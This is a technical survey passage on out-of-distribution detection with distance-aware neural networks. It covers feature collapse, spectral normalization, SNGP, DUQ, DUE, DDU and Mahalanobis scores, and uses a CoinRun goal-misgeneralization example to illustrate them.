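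The AUROC now varied greatly between networks. It was 0.714 for LeNet, an early and simple design, and 0.890 for VGG-16, a deeper one. For ResNet-18 with spectral normalization it was 0.999. ResNet-18 has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalization rescales each weight matrix so that its largest singular value stays under a chosen bound. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute the poor results of LeNet and VGG-16 to feature collapse.

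Mukhoti and colleagues have weaker evidence for collapse than for its absence. Two images with the same features have the same density, so if no clothing image has the density of a digit, no clothing image has a digit's features. But images with the same density can have very different features, as they acknowledge in a footnote. For example, the features can lie on opposite sides of a class center. Overlapping densities may therefore result from a poor choice of score rather than from collapse.

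Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) reran the experiment in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*. They also tested ResNet-18 without spectral normalization and measured density at an earlier layer of VGG-16 as well as at the last layer of its encoder.

| Network | AUROC, Mukhoti and colleagues | AUROC, Jimenez and Katzfuss |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.714 | not tested |
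| VGG-16 | 0.890 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16, earlier layer | not tested | 1.0 |
| ResNet-18 | not tested | 0.99 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 0.999 | 0.99 |

Spectral normalization made no difference to ResNet-18 at this precision, so the contrast in the original demonstration comes mostly from the design of the networks. The earlier layer of VGG-16 provides better evidence of collapse than the original overlap, because the same network separated clothing from digits almost perfectly at that layer and less well by the end of the encoder.

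Jimenez and Katzfuss observed a similar loss in a small network trained on the problem with x₁ and x₂. In one training example, they changed only x₂, which doesn't affect the label. With a loose bound on the weights, an early layer gave the original and altered inputs different features, but the next layer merged them. With a tighter bound, their features stayed distinct through the last layer before the output.

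### Neural collapse

Feature collapse is easy to confuse with neural collapse, a pattern that often appears when training continues after the network has stopped making errors on its training data. Jimenez and Katzfuss list four signs of it:

- The features of training inputs in the same class converge on that class's average.
- The class averages, measured from their common center, have equal lengths and spread as far apart as possible, at equal angles.
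- The weights of the output layer line up with the class averages.
- The network's decision becomes the same as choosing the nearest class average.

The four properties of neural collapse describe the training classes and don't determine where an unfamiliar input's features will be. Suppose a network trained on dogs and cats gives every dog one set of features and every cat another. A monitor can still flag a mouse if its features are far from both. If the dogs' and cats' features stay widely spread but the mouse's features are among the cats', the network has feature collapse without neural collapse. The two are still related, because an encoder that removes the differences between one cat and another may also remove the differences between cats and mice.

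Jimenez and Katzfuss use this relation to look for collapse without unfamiliar data. At each layer, they divide the variance within classes by the total variance and count the layer as collapsed if the ratio is below 0.2. For example, if two equally common classes have averages of −2 and 2 on a single feature, and each has a variance of 0.5, the total variance is 4.5 and the ratio is 0.11. They also check how accurately the layer classifies images by the nearest class average, since a layer that keeps every detail of the input may not separate the classes.

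In a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio fell below 0.2 before the end of the encoder. Some layers before that point could classify images about as accurately as the final layer. Spectral normalization delayed the fall until the last layer. The ratio is an indirect measure, because a layer can preserve variation among cats and still lose the difference between a cat and a mouse. Even so, using the ratio to choose a layer of VGG-16 worked on Dirty-MNIST.

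### The familiarity hypothesis

Detectors built on ordinary classifiers can work even though an encoder can drop many differences between inputs. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that these detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. For example, an animal classifier may have features for fur, ears and legs. A photograph of a teapot activates few of them, so the detector flags it even though the network has no feature for a spout.

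The hypothesis is consistent with the good performance of scores that respond to the size of the feature vector, since an image with few familiar parts should produce a small one. It also implies that an unfamiliar object can go unnoticed next to a familiar one. If a photograph contains a dog and an unfamiliar teapot, for example, the dog still activates the usual features. In Ming and colleagues' birdless landscapes, the familiar background had a similar effect.

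Such detectors often struggle with new categories that closely resemble known ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which classifiers tend to mistake these categories for familiar ones with high confidence. This limits the detectors, but it is consistent with Dietterich and Guyer's account. A wolf has nearly all the features of a husky, so a detector that looks for missing features is likely to accept a wolf as a husky.

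There is better evidence that features learned for classification can sometimes register something new. Li and colleagues got better results by keeping only the most useful directions in feature space, so some information about novelty must have survived in the features, even though the standard score used it poorly. In the plane with two clusters, a constrained encoder also kept the point from the empty region away from both clusters, but a two-dimensional example is weak evidence about photographs.

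The hypothesis suggests that a moved coin is a particularly difficult case of goal misgeneralization to detect. A CoinRun level with the coin halfway along still contains a coin, a wall and the usual monsters, so no familiar object is missing and only the arrangement is new. A detector that relies on missing features could flag the level only if the encoder had learned a feature for a coin beside a wall.

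## Constraining a network so that its features preserve distance

To prevent feature collapse, several methods constrain the encoder during training. They aim for a bi-Lipschitz encoder, one that shrinks distances by no more than one fixed factor and stretches them by no more than another. An encoder h meets this condition if there are positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

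$$L_1\,d_X(x,x')\ \le\ \|h(x)-h(x')\|\ \le\ L_2\,d_X(x,x').$$

The lower bound prevents feature collapse. If an input is at distance D from the nearest training input, its features are at least L₁D away from those of every training input. The upper bound keeps small, meaningless changes, such as pixel noise, from moving the features far and making a familiar input look new.

A monitor needs both bounds because it compares inputs with each other. Suppose a familiar input is at distance d from its nearest training input and an unfamiliar one is at distance D. The condition guarantees that the unfamiliar input is also farther away in feature space only if L₁D > L₂d, or equivalently D/d > L₂/L₁. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (Kinoshita and Toyoizumi, 2024) calls L₂/L₁ the distortion.

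In the two-number CoinRun example, the encoder that returns (w, 0) is not bi-Lipschitz, because it has no positive L₁. The encoder that returns (w, 0.01c) is bi-Lipschitz, with L₁ = 0.01, L₂ = 1 and a distortion of 100, even though it nearly removes the coin from the features. The bi-Lipschitz condition therefore rules out complete collapse, but preventing near-collapse also requires a small distortion.

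### The gradient penalty

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), a 2020 method by van Amersfoort and colleagues, adds a two-sided gradient penalty to the training loss. The gradient measures how fast the network's output changes as the input changes, and the penalty discourages gradients that are too small as well as those that are too large.

Mukhoti and colleagues describe this as a penalty on the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of the features' rates of change with respect to each input. A single norm can have the right size while the encoder ignores some directions completely. The Jacobian of the encoder (w, 0) is

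$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and its norm is exactly 1. A penalty with a target of 1 would accept this encoder, even though it discards the coin.

The penalty also only encourages the network to be bi-Lipschitz. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi point out that it doesn't guarantee this or give bounds on the network's bi-Lipschitz constants. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that the method takes a lot of computation, because training has to differentiate the gradient itself. Liu and colleagues report that it can make the training of deep residual networks unstable. In their experiments, it constrained networks too much on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

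### Spectral normalization

SNGP and the method of Mukhoti and colleagues use spectral normalization instead, which Mukhoti and colleagues describe as much faster and more stable. It works together with residual connections. A residual block adds its input to the output of a small subnetwork g:

$$h_l(x)=x+g_l(x),\qquad g_l(x)=a(W_lx+b_l).$$

The activation function a acts on each number separately, and common choices of a never increase distances. So g stretches distances by a factor of at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix W, which is the matrix's largest singular value. Limiting that norm therefore limits how much g can stretch distances.

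Calculating the norm exactly at every training step would be slow, so training estimates it by power iteration. The procedure starts with a random vector u of length 1 and repeats

$$v\leftarrow\frac{W^{\top}u}{\|W^{\top}u\|},\qquad u\leftarrow\frac{Wv}{\|Wv\|},\qquad \hat\lambda=u^{\top}Wv.$$

Each round turns v further toward the direction that W stretches most. Suppose W stretches one axis by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, and u starts halfway between the axes. The first round gives an estimate of 2.86 and the second gives 2.998, while the true value is 3. Liu and colleagues found that one round per training step was enough. Implementations usually keep u from one step to the next, so the estimate improves as training continues.

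Training then rescales the matrix according to a chosen bound c:

$$W\leftarrow\begin{cases}c\,W/\hat\lambda & \text{if } \hat\lambda>c,\\ W & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A matrix already within the bound stays as it is. The estimate can be lower than the true norm but not higher, so the rescaled matrix may slightly exceed the bound. In the example, rescaling after a single round would leave a norm of about 1.05c.

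### Why a residual block preserves distance

Suppose g is α-Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches distances by at most a factor α, with α below 1. For two inputs x and x′, the difference between the block's outputs is

$$h(x)-h(x')=(x-x')+\big(g(x)-g(x')\big).$$

The second term is at most α‖x − x′‖ long. At worst it points the same way as the first term and lengthens it by that amount, or points the opposite way and shortens it by that amount. Therefore

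$$(1-\alpha)\,\|x-x'\|\ \le\ \|h(x)-h(x')\|\ \le\ (1+\alpha)\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The lower bound comes from the residual connection. In a plain layer, a cap on the spectral norm limits stretching but allows any amount of shrinking. Even a weight matrix of zeros satisfies the cap. The theorem in Liu and colleagues' paper includes α = 1, but the proof holds only for α < 1. At α = 1, g(x) could equal −x, and the block x + g(x) would map every input to zero.

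In a stack of blocks the factors multiply, so n blocks have bounds of (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ. For 12 blocks this gives:

| α | Lower bound L₁ | Upper bound L₂ | Distortion L₂/L₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 | 530,000 |
| 0.95 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |

With α = 0.5, an unfamiliar input would have to be more than 530,000 times as far from the training data as a familiar one for the theorem to guarantee that the features keep the two distances in the right order. With α = 0.95, the lower bound is about the size of a double-precision rounding error.

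A network can reach these worst cases. Suppose that in each of 12 blocks g returns (αw, −αc), so that the block stretches the wall's distance and shrinks the coin's. In the earlier example, moving the coin put the input (8, 2) at a distance of 4.24 from the nearest training input. In feature space, the distance to the nearest training input is 1.7 with α = 0.1 and 0.0015 with α = 0.5. With α = 0.5, moving the wall by one step shifts the features by 130. The training loss would not penalize this distortion.

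### The bounds used in practice

Liu and colleagues treat c as a setting to tune, and recommend the smallest value that keeps the original network's accuracy. Their benchmark experiments used these values:

| Task | c |
|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet) | 6 |
| Bacterial DNA sequences | 10 |
| Requests to a dialogue system (CLINC) | 0.95 |

The theorem covers none of these cases. With c = 6, the lower bound for one block is 1 − 6 = −5, which has no effect because distances are never negative. The DNA network has one convolutional layer and two dense layers in sequence, without residual connections, so the theorem would not apply at any c. For the dialogue task, c is below 1, but Liu and colleagues normalized only one layer on top of the language model BERT, and that layer has no residual connection either.

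The values of c for photographs are high because smaller values hurt accuracy. According to Liu and colleagues, this happens because the usual technique doesn't control the true spectral norm of a convolution precisely, and other parts of the network, such as batch normalization, can rescale a layer in unexpected ways. For the same reasons, c is not the real Lipschitz constant of g. A network trained with c = 6 may still preserve distance well, but only experiments can show whether it does.

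Liu and colleagues suggest that a loose bound might also help by limiting how much training stretches features along the few directions that separate the classes. Without a bound on each layer, this stretching is enormous, so all other differences become relatively small. The explanation is plausible, but the proven bound is weak. If α is 6, twelve blocks can stretch a distance by a factor of 7¹², or about 14 billion.

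A 2021 theoretical analysis by Smith and colleagues supports using spectral normalization in real image networks. Liu and colleagues summarize it as showing that residual networks approximately preserve distance for the low-frequency part of an image, meaning its broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness. A coin that covers a few pixels is mostly high-frequency detail, so this result gives little assurance that the network preserves distance when only the coin changes.

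Bounding each layer separately is also a crude way to control a whole network's sensitivity. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi fitted several kinds of network to a function with a sudden jump, which calls for the steepest slope the bound allows. A network with spectral normalization reached 80% of the permitted slope when the bound was 5, but only 32.5% when it was 50. The trained network doesn't reach the product of its layers' limits, so a designer who wants a given overall sensitivity has to guess what bound to set.

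The constraint can also worsen a network's performance. Franchi and colleagues trained networks to label every pixel of a street scene, and measured the overlap between the predicted and true regions. On Cityscapes, a set of photographs of city streets, a Lipschitz constraint reduced the overlap from 76.8% to 58.4%. But on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 88.0% without the constraint and 88.5% with it.

### Fewer dimensions, and distance between pixels

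The theorem requires the input and the features to have the same number of dimensions, since a residual block has to add one to the other. But image networks usually reduce the number of dimensions. A CIFAR photograph, for example, consists of 3,072 numbers, while a typical encoder returns a few hundred. Any continuous map to fewer dimensions must give some different inputs the same features. Liu and colleagues accept this, and describe strict preservation of distance as impossible and probably undesirable.

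One argument is that an encoder can approximately preserve distances despite a large reduction in dimension, because real photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. The encoder could preserve distances within that part and ignore the rest. This helps with familiar images, but an unfamiliar image may differ from them in the directions that the encoder ignores.

The other limit is the choice of distance measure. Spectral normalization preserves straight-line distance between inputs, which for images means comparing them pixel by pixel. Postels and colleagues note that a suitable distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional inputs. Suppose moving a coin changes 32 pixels and new background artwork changes 3,000, each by the same amount. The distance grows with the square root of the number of changed pixels, so the new background is almost ten times as far from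 the training data as the moved coin. An encoder that preserved distance perfectly would also place the new background farther away, and the monitor would react far more strongly to this harmless change than to the moved coin.

Liu and colleagues discuss the same problem for sentences, where adding "not" changes one word but reverses the meaning. They argue that preserving surface distance still partly preserves distance in meaning, as long as the two differ by a finite factor. The lower bound shrinks by that factor, so if moving the coin changes the meaning 100 times more than it changes the pixels, the effective lower bound is L₁/100.

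### The concentration objection

Franchi and colleagues argue that networks with small Lipschitz constants are a mistake because they make feature collapse worse. Their evidence is a theorem about concentration. Let X be a random input with d independent Gaussian coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance σ², and let f be a function that returns one number and stretches distances by at most K. Then, for every t > 0,

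$$P\big(|f(X)-\mathbb{E}f(X)|>t\big)\ \le\ 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{2K^2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A smaller K makes the right-hand side smaller, so the values of f concentrate more closely around their mean. Franchi and colleagues interpret this as increased collapse. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024) restate the theorem and draw the same conclusion in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*.

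The conclusion doesn't follow. Dividing all of an encoder's features by 100 also divides K by 100, and the features crowd together as the theorem requires. But the distances between familiar inputs and those between familiar and unfamiliar ones shrink by the same factor, so a monitor that ranks inputs by distance gives exactly the same ranking. The formula has the same property. Writing t as sK gives

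$$P\big(|f(X)-\mathbb{E}f(X)|>sK\big)\ \le\ 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

and K disappears from the right-hand side. Collapse depends on how much the encoder shrinks some distances relative to others, which is the distortion L₂/L₁. Rescaling leaves that ratio unchanged, and the theorem doesn't involve L₁ at all.

The theorem also covers only functions that return a single number, whereas an encoder returns many. The identity map, which returns its input unchanged, preserves every distance exactly, even though each of its coordinates has K = 1 and is rarely more than three σ from its mean.

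In a residual network, the small constant α applies to g, not to the whole encoder. As α approaches 0, each block approaches the identity map and both of its bounds approach 1. Smaller constants therefore reduce distortion, but a block that hardly changes its input can't learn much.

The objection is partly right when a later step uses a fixed scale. With the similarity measure exp(−r²/2), two inputs at a distance of 5 have a similarity of about 0.000004. If the encoder shrinks that distance to 0.05, their similarity is 0.999, and the monitor can no longer tell them apart. But rescaling the measure solves this, because the encoder hasn't lost any information.

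Both papers propose methods that don't put a Lipschitz constraint on the encoder. The methods compare an input's features with learned reference vectors (prototypes) and use extra loss terms to keep the prototypes from merging. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as distance-preserving, but their proposition gives only an upper bound, which an encoder that gives every input the same features would satisfy. The comparison also uses only the angle between vectors, so feature vectors that differ only in length get identical results. Franchi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the encoder will keep familiar and unfamiliar inputs apart.

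### Other ways to keep information

Postels and colleagues distinguish methods that preserve a chosen distance from methods that make the encoder keep more information about its input. Reconstruction is a method of the second kind, in which another network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the input from the features, and training penalizes its errors. Franchi and colleagues warn that with large images this can make a network concentrate on useless detail. A small coin also contributes little to the total error, so the error can be low even if the features omit the coin.

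Contrastive training teaches the encoder to tell inputs apart while giving similar features to altered versions of the same input, such as a rotated photograph. Liu and colleagues see this as a way to build in knowledge of which changes matter, whereas spectral normalization treats all directions alike. That knowledge has to suit the task. If the alterations include moving objects around the screen, for example, the encoder learns to ignore the coin's position.

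Invertible networks can't discard information before their final classification step, because each layer's input can be recovered from its output. A residual network is invertible if every g has a Lipschitz constant below 1. But invertibility alone doesn't limit how much a network distorts distances. For example, the encoder (w, 0.01c) is invertible, since multiplying its second feature by 100 restores the coin's distance, but it still makes the displaced coin hard to notice.

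Kinoshita and Toyoizumi take the most direct approach, which is to build a network with both bounds set in advance. They start with a network G(y) whose output is a convex function of its input, and add a quadratic term:

$$F(y)=G(y)+\frac{1}{2\beta}\|y\|^2.$$

For each input x, the network finds the y that maximizes ⟨y, x⟩ − F(y) and returns y + αx. The quadratic term keeps the best y from moving more than β times as far as x does. Because F is convex, the best y never moves against the change in x, so it can't cancel the change in αx. The whole network therefore has a lower bound of α and an upper bound of α + β, however many layers G has. With α = 2 and β = 4, the bounds are 2 and 6, so the distortion is at most 3.

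To achieve this precision, the network has to solve an optimization problem for every input, and Kinoshita and Toyoizumi put the computation for one iteration at roughly ten times that of an ordinary network. The basic version can represent only gradients of convex functions, so it cannot represent even a quarter-turn of a plane, although a rotation preserves every distance. The distance the network preserves is still the one between raw inputs.

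Kinoshita and Toyoizumi replaced DUQ's gradient penalty with this design and trained the network to classify pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The AUROC for detecting handwritten digits as unfamiliar rose from 0.862 to 0.896, and for letters in unusual typefaces from 0.900 to 0.964. But they set α = 0 and β = 3, which made the guaranteed lower bound zero, so a guarantee against feature collapse can't explain the improvement.

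## Turning features into a distance score

A monitor needs one number to compare with a threshold, but an encoder returns hundreds. Some methods compute that number by comparing an input's features with those of individual training inputs, and others compare the input's features with a summary of each class.

### A Gaussian process with one training point

SNGP's output layer approximates a Gaussian process. For an exact one, let K hold the similarities between training inputs, let **k**(x) hold the similarities between a new input x and each training input, and let s² be the noise variance. The predictive variance is

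$$v(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(K+s^2I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}(x).$$

Suppose there is a single training input at distance d from x, the kernel is exp(−d²/2) and the noise is 0.1. The formula becomes

$$v=1-\frac{e^{-d^2}}{1.1}.$$

The variance is 0.09 at d = 0, 0.67 at d = 1, 0.98 at d = 2 and 0.9999 at d = 3. Because it saturates, inputs at distances 3 and 30 get practically the same score. This is harmless if both are well above the threshold, but if ordinary new inputs are already 3 units from the nearest training input, almost everything scores close to 1. To prevent this, implementations divide distances by a length-scale. With a length-scale of 2, the variance at a distance of 3 is 0.90.

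In the earlier example with the wall and the coin, the level with the displaced coin was 4.24 from the nearest training input, but their features were only 0.06 apart. The variance would be almost 1 at a distance of 4.24, but at 0.06 it is 0.094, compared with 0.091 for the training input itself, so the score hardly changes.

### SNGP's output layer

An exact Gaussian process needs the similarity of every pair of training inputs. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is a table of 2.5 billion numbers, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of images. SNGP avoids the table by using random Fourier features, a list of D cosine waves computed from the encoder's features h(x):

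$$\phi(x)=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{D}}\;\cos\big(Wh(x)+b\big).$$

The entries of W are random draws from a standard normal distribution, the entries of b are random angles between 0 and 2π, and σ² sets the overall scale. The average of φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) over these draws is the kernel, σ² exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖²/2). The Gaussian process then reduces to a linear model on φ(x), with D weights β for each class. Liu and colleagues use 1,024 waves for images, so the largest matrix has about a million entries regardless of the number of training images.

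The uncertainty comes from a Laplace approximation, which puts a normal distribution around the trained weights and makes it narrower where the loss rises more steeply. With two classes, the inverse of its covariance matrix is

$$P=\tau I+\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^{\top},$$

where pᵢ is the predicted probability for training input i. Liu and colleagues call τ the prior variance, but in this formula it acts as the inverse of a variance.

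Training takes four steps:

1. Draw W and b at random and keep them fixed.
2. For each batch of training inputs, adjust the encoder and β by gradient descent on the usual classification loss plus a penalty on large values of β. Then apply spectral normalization to the encoder.
3. In the last pass through the data, start with P = τI and add p(1 − p)φφᵀ for each input.
4. Invert P once to get the covariance matrix Σ.

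Strictly, the encoder should stay fixed during the third step, because P depends on its features. Liu and colleagues let it keep training and found no significant effect, probably because the features hardly change by then.

Prediction also takes four steps:

1. Compute h(x) and φ(x).
2. Compute each class's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, as m = φ(x)ᵀβ.
3. Compute the variance v = φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x).
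4. Divide every logit by √(1 + πv/8) and convert the results to probabilities with the softmax function.

The third step takes about a million multiplications, and the whole procedure needs only one pass through the network.

The factor p(1 − p) means that a training input reduces the variance less when the model is confident about it. With τ and σ² both 1, a single training input with p = 0.5 lowers the variance at its own position from 1 to 0.80, but one with p = 0.99 lowers it only to 0.99. A thousand identical inputs with p = 0.99 are needed to lower the variance to 0.09, the value that one point gave in the exact calculation. A rare but easily classified training input can therefore still look unfamiliar.

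With more than two classes, each class should have its own covariance matrix. To save computation, Liu and colleagues use one matrix for all classes, based on the probability of the most likely class. This matrix is a lower bound on the separate covariances, although they describe it as an upper bound. The product p(1 − p) is at least as large for the most likely class as for any other class, so P is larger and the variance smaller.

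### From variance to confidence

The last prediction step is a mean-field approximation, which replaces an average over many possible logits with one adjusted logit. Suppose a two-class network has a logit of 4, which corresponds to a confidence of 98.2%. A variance of 1 lowers the confidence to 96.7%, and a variance of 20 lowers it to 79%. Far from the training data, the unadjusted logit also tends to zero, so the prediction approaches equal probability for every class, which is the best prediction there under the minimax argument.

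Changing σ² rescales all the variances without changing their order, but it changes the confidence, so Liu and colleagues tune σ² on held-out familiar data. In their main experiments, they rank inputs by the adjusted probability of the most likely class rather than by v. That probability can be low because an input is unfamiliar or because it is ambiguous.

They also test an alternative, the Dempster–Shafer score, which depends on the size of the logits. For K classes it is

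$$u(x)=\frac{K}{K+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{m_k(x)}}.$$

Suppose a digit classifier is given an ambiguous digit and outputs logits of 8 for the classes "3" and "8" and −2 for the other eight. For an unfamiliar image, it outputs a logit of 2.2 for one class and 0 for the other nine. The highest probability is about 50% in both cases, but the Dempster–Shafer score is 0.002 for the ambiguous digit and 0.36 for the unfamiliar image. The score distinguishes such cases only if unfamiliar inputs get small logits, which an ordinary output layer does not ensure.

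### What the random features cost

The random features only approximate the kernel. With 1,024 waves, the typical error in a similarity is about 0.03 when two inputs are far apart. The true similarity falls below that at a distance of about 2.6, so beyond this distance the estimated similarity is mostly noise. In a one-dimensional test by Liu and colleagues, the approximation closely matched an exact Gaussian process, apart from periodic ripples.

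Van Amersfoort and colleagues raise a more serious objection in their 2021 paper. A cosine wave doesn't fade with distance, so training inputs in one region also pin down weights that determine predictions elsewhere. The model has a fixed number of weights, and enough data will pin down all of them. The researchers trained SNGP on one-dimensional data with a gap in the middle. Its uncertainty in the gap was high with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was indistinguishable from the uncertainty in regions full of data. An exact Gaussian process would stay uncertain in the gap. The Bayesian output layer that Li and colleagues tested had a similar weakness, getting worse at detection as its training set grew.

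A percentile threshold would compensate if the variance fell by the same factor everywhere, but it can't restore lost contrast between the gap and the rest. Using more waves delays the problem, but the computation required grows with the square of the number of waves.

### Class centers and inducing points

DUQ, the 2020 method with a gradient penalty, compares an input with one center per class. In its simplest form the score is the similarity to the closest center,

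$$s(x)=\max_c\ \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-e_c\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where e_c is the center of class c and ℓ is the length-scale. A low value marks the input as unfamiliar. The score itself is cheap, but van Amersfoort and colleagues found that training took 3.5 times as long as for an ordinary network. When Mukhoti and colleagues tried DUQ on CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes, training didn't converge.

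DUE, the method in van Amersfoort and colleagues' 2021 paper, keeps the Gaussian process but summarizes the training set with a few inducing points. These are artificial points in feature space, and training adjusts their positions along with the encoder. Let Z be the set of inducing points, K_Z the table of their similarities to each other, **k**_Z(x) their similarities to x, and S the remaining uncertainty about the function's values at those points. The variance is

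$$v(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}_Z(x)^{\top}K_Z^{-1}\,(K_Z-S)\,K_Z^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}_Z(x).$$

When x is far from every inducing point, **k**_Z(x) is almost zero and the variance returns to its maximum. This holds for any training set size, so DUE avoids the shrinking uncertainty that affects SNGP.

The researchers cluster the features of 1,000 random training images and use the cluster centers as starting positions for the inducing points. They set the initial length-scale to the average distance between those features, which guards against early saturation. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, and using 1,000 made no significant difference to accuracy or to how well the probabilities fitted the test labels. An epoch, one pass through the training data, took 1 minute 47 seconds, compared with 1 minute 43 seconds for the ordinary network.

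With ten inducing points for ten classes, DUE measures something close to DUQ's distance from class centers. A familiar but unusual image can score as unfamiliar if no inducing point is near it. Liu and colleagues found that, unlike an exact Gaussian process, one with inducing points did not return to a mean prediction of zero in regions without data. They note that a more modern version may fix this.

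For classification, DUE draws 32 samples of the logits, averages the resulting probabilities and uses the entropy of the average as its score. The entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely, so the score is also high for ambiguous inputs.

### One Gaussian per class

DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) is the density method that Mukhoti and colleagues used on Dirty-MNIST. It keeps the ordinary softmax output and fits the density model after training. For each class c, one pass through the training data gives the average features μ_c, their covariance Σ_c and the class's share of the data π_c. The density at features z is

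$$q(z)=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c).$$

DDU then checks the density. If it is low, DDU reports the input as unfamiliar and ignores the classifier's answer. If it is high, DDU uses the entropy of the softmax output to decide whether the input is ambiguous.

Mukhoti and colleagues use separate models for classification and density because one model usually can't do both well. The best classifier maximizes the probability of the labels given the features, while the best density model maximizes the probability of the features. They illustrate the conflict with artificial data in which 4% of the labels were wrong. The Gaussian model assigned no uncertainty to a point that the wrong labels had made ambiguous.

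Estimating a full covariance matrix for each class takes a lot of data. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, while ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class, too few to give an invertible covariance matrix without some adjustment. Liu and colleagues call such methods computationally prohibitive for tasks with as many classes as ImageNet, but Mukhoti and colleagues ran DDU on ImageNet.

### Mahalanobis distance and its variants

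The Mahalanobis distance uses the same class averages as DDU but a single covariance matrix Σ, which pools the deviations of all training inputs from their own class average. In squared form, the distance to class c is

$$M_c(x)=\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big),$$

and the score is the smallest M_c over all classes. If the features have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 0.5 adds 0.25 in the first direction and 25 in the second.

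The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts M₀, the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without regard to class:

$$M_{\rm rel}(x)=\min_c\big(M_c(x)-M_0(x)\big).$$

Suppose two equally common classes are described by two features. The first feature separates the classes. Its mean is −2 in one class and 2 in the other, and its variance is 0.5 within each class and 4.5 overall. The second feature describes the background and has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both classes.

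| Features of the input | Plain distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), typical of a class | 0 | −0.9 |
| (2, 4), typical object on a strange background | 16 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0), midway between the classes | 8 | 8 |

The strange background adds 16 to both M_c and M₀, so it cancels in the relative distance. This helps when unusual backgrounds cause false alarms. Liu and colleagues found that the plain distance did much worse than the relative one on SNGP's features when the unfamiliar images resembled the training data. They suggest that SNGP's encoder preserves background features that distort the plain distance.

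The same cancellation could hide a moved coin. For a CoinRun agent, the classes would be its possible moves, and the gap between coin and wall doesn't help separate them. If the encoder kept that gap as a separate feature with a little noise, the plain distance would flag a moved coin, but in the relative distance the change would cancel out, as it does for a strange background.

Mahalanobis++ (Müller and Hein, 2025) divides each feature vector by its length before fitting the averages and the covariance. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) states that this brings the features closer to the normal distributions that the method assumes. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) notes that earlier work found the plain distance unstable on ImageNet and that normalization resolved much of the problem.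 But normalization also makes the feature vectors (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) identical. If unfamiliar inputs produce short feature vectors, as the familiarity hypothesis implies, this step removes a useful signal.

Kim and Yoon's own method adds the variance of an input's distances to the different classes. A familiar input is usually close to one class and far from all the others, so its distances vary a lot. For example, with ten classes, if a familiar input is at distance 1 from one class and 10 from the rest, its distances have a variance of 7.3. If an unfamiliar input is at distance 5 from one class and 10 from the rest, the variance is 2.25.

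### Nearest neighbors

Class averages can mislead when a class has an irregular shape. If its features form a ring with a radius of 5, their average is at the empty center, and an input there gets a Mahalanobis distance of zero. A nearest-neighbor score instead measures the distance to the closest training input, which would be about 5 at the center of the ring. Using the distance to the k-th closest input makes the score less sensitive to a single stray example.

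The drawback is that the monitor has to store the features of the whole training set and search them for every new input. The table gives the storage needed for an encoder with 640 features trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images in ten classes, and counts each covariance matrix in full.

| Method | Compares the input with | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Ten class centers | At least 6,400 |
| DUE | Ten inducing points | About 7,500 |
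| Mahalanobis | Ten class averages, one covariance | 0.42 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, plus one Gaussian for all the data | 0.83 million |
| SNGP | Random waves and the covariance of their weights | 1.7 million |
| DDU | Ten class averages, ten covariances | 4.1 million |
| Nearest neighbors | All the training features | 32 million |

None of these scores is best for every network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which scores would suit a network from eight measurements of neural collapse in its training features, without using any unfamiliar images for that network. They fitted the predictor on one network design, VGG-13, and applied it to another, ResNet-18. The predicted shortlists reduced the average shortfall from the best available score by 55–80% compared with always using the strongest single score. This comparison favors the shortlists because it counts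 only the best score on each one, which someone with no unfamiliar images could not identify.

### Setting the threshold

Mukhoti and colleagues set their threshold at what they call a 99% quantile of the training set's density, which presumably means flagging the least dense 1%. Kim and Yoon describe the more common practice of choosing a threshold that accepts 95% of held-out familiar data, for a false positive rate of 5%.

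Held-out data are safer for setting a threshold because training inputs get unusually low scores. In the one-point Gaussian process, the training input scores 0.09, while an ordinary new input at a distance of 0.3 scores 0.17. A threshold just above 0.09 would flag the new input. The problem is worst for nearest neighbors, since the closest match to a training input is the input itself, at a distance of zero.

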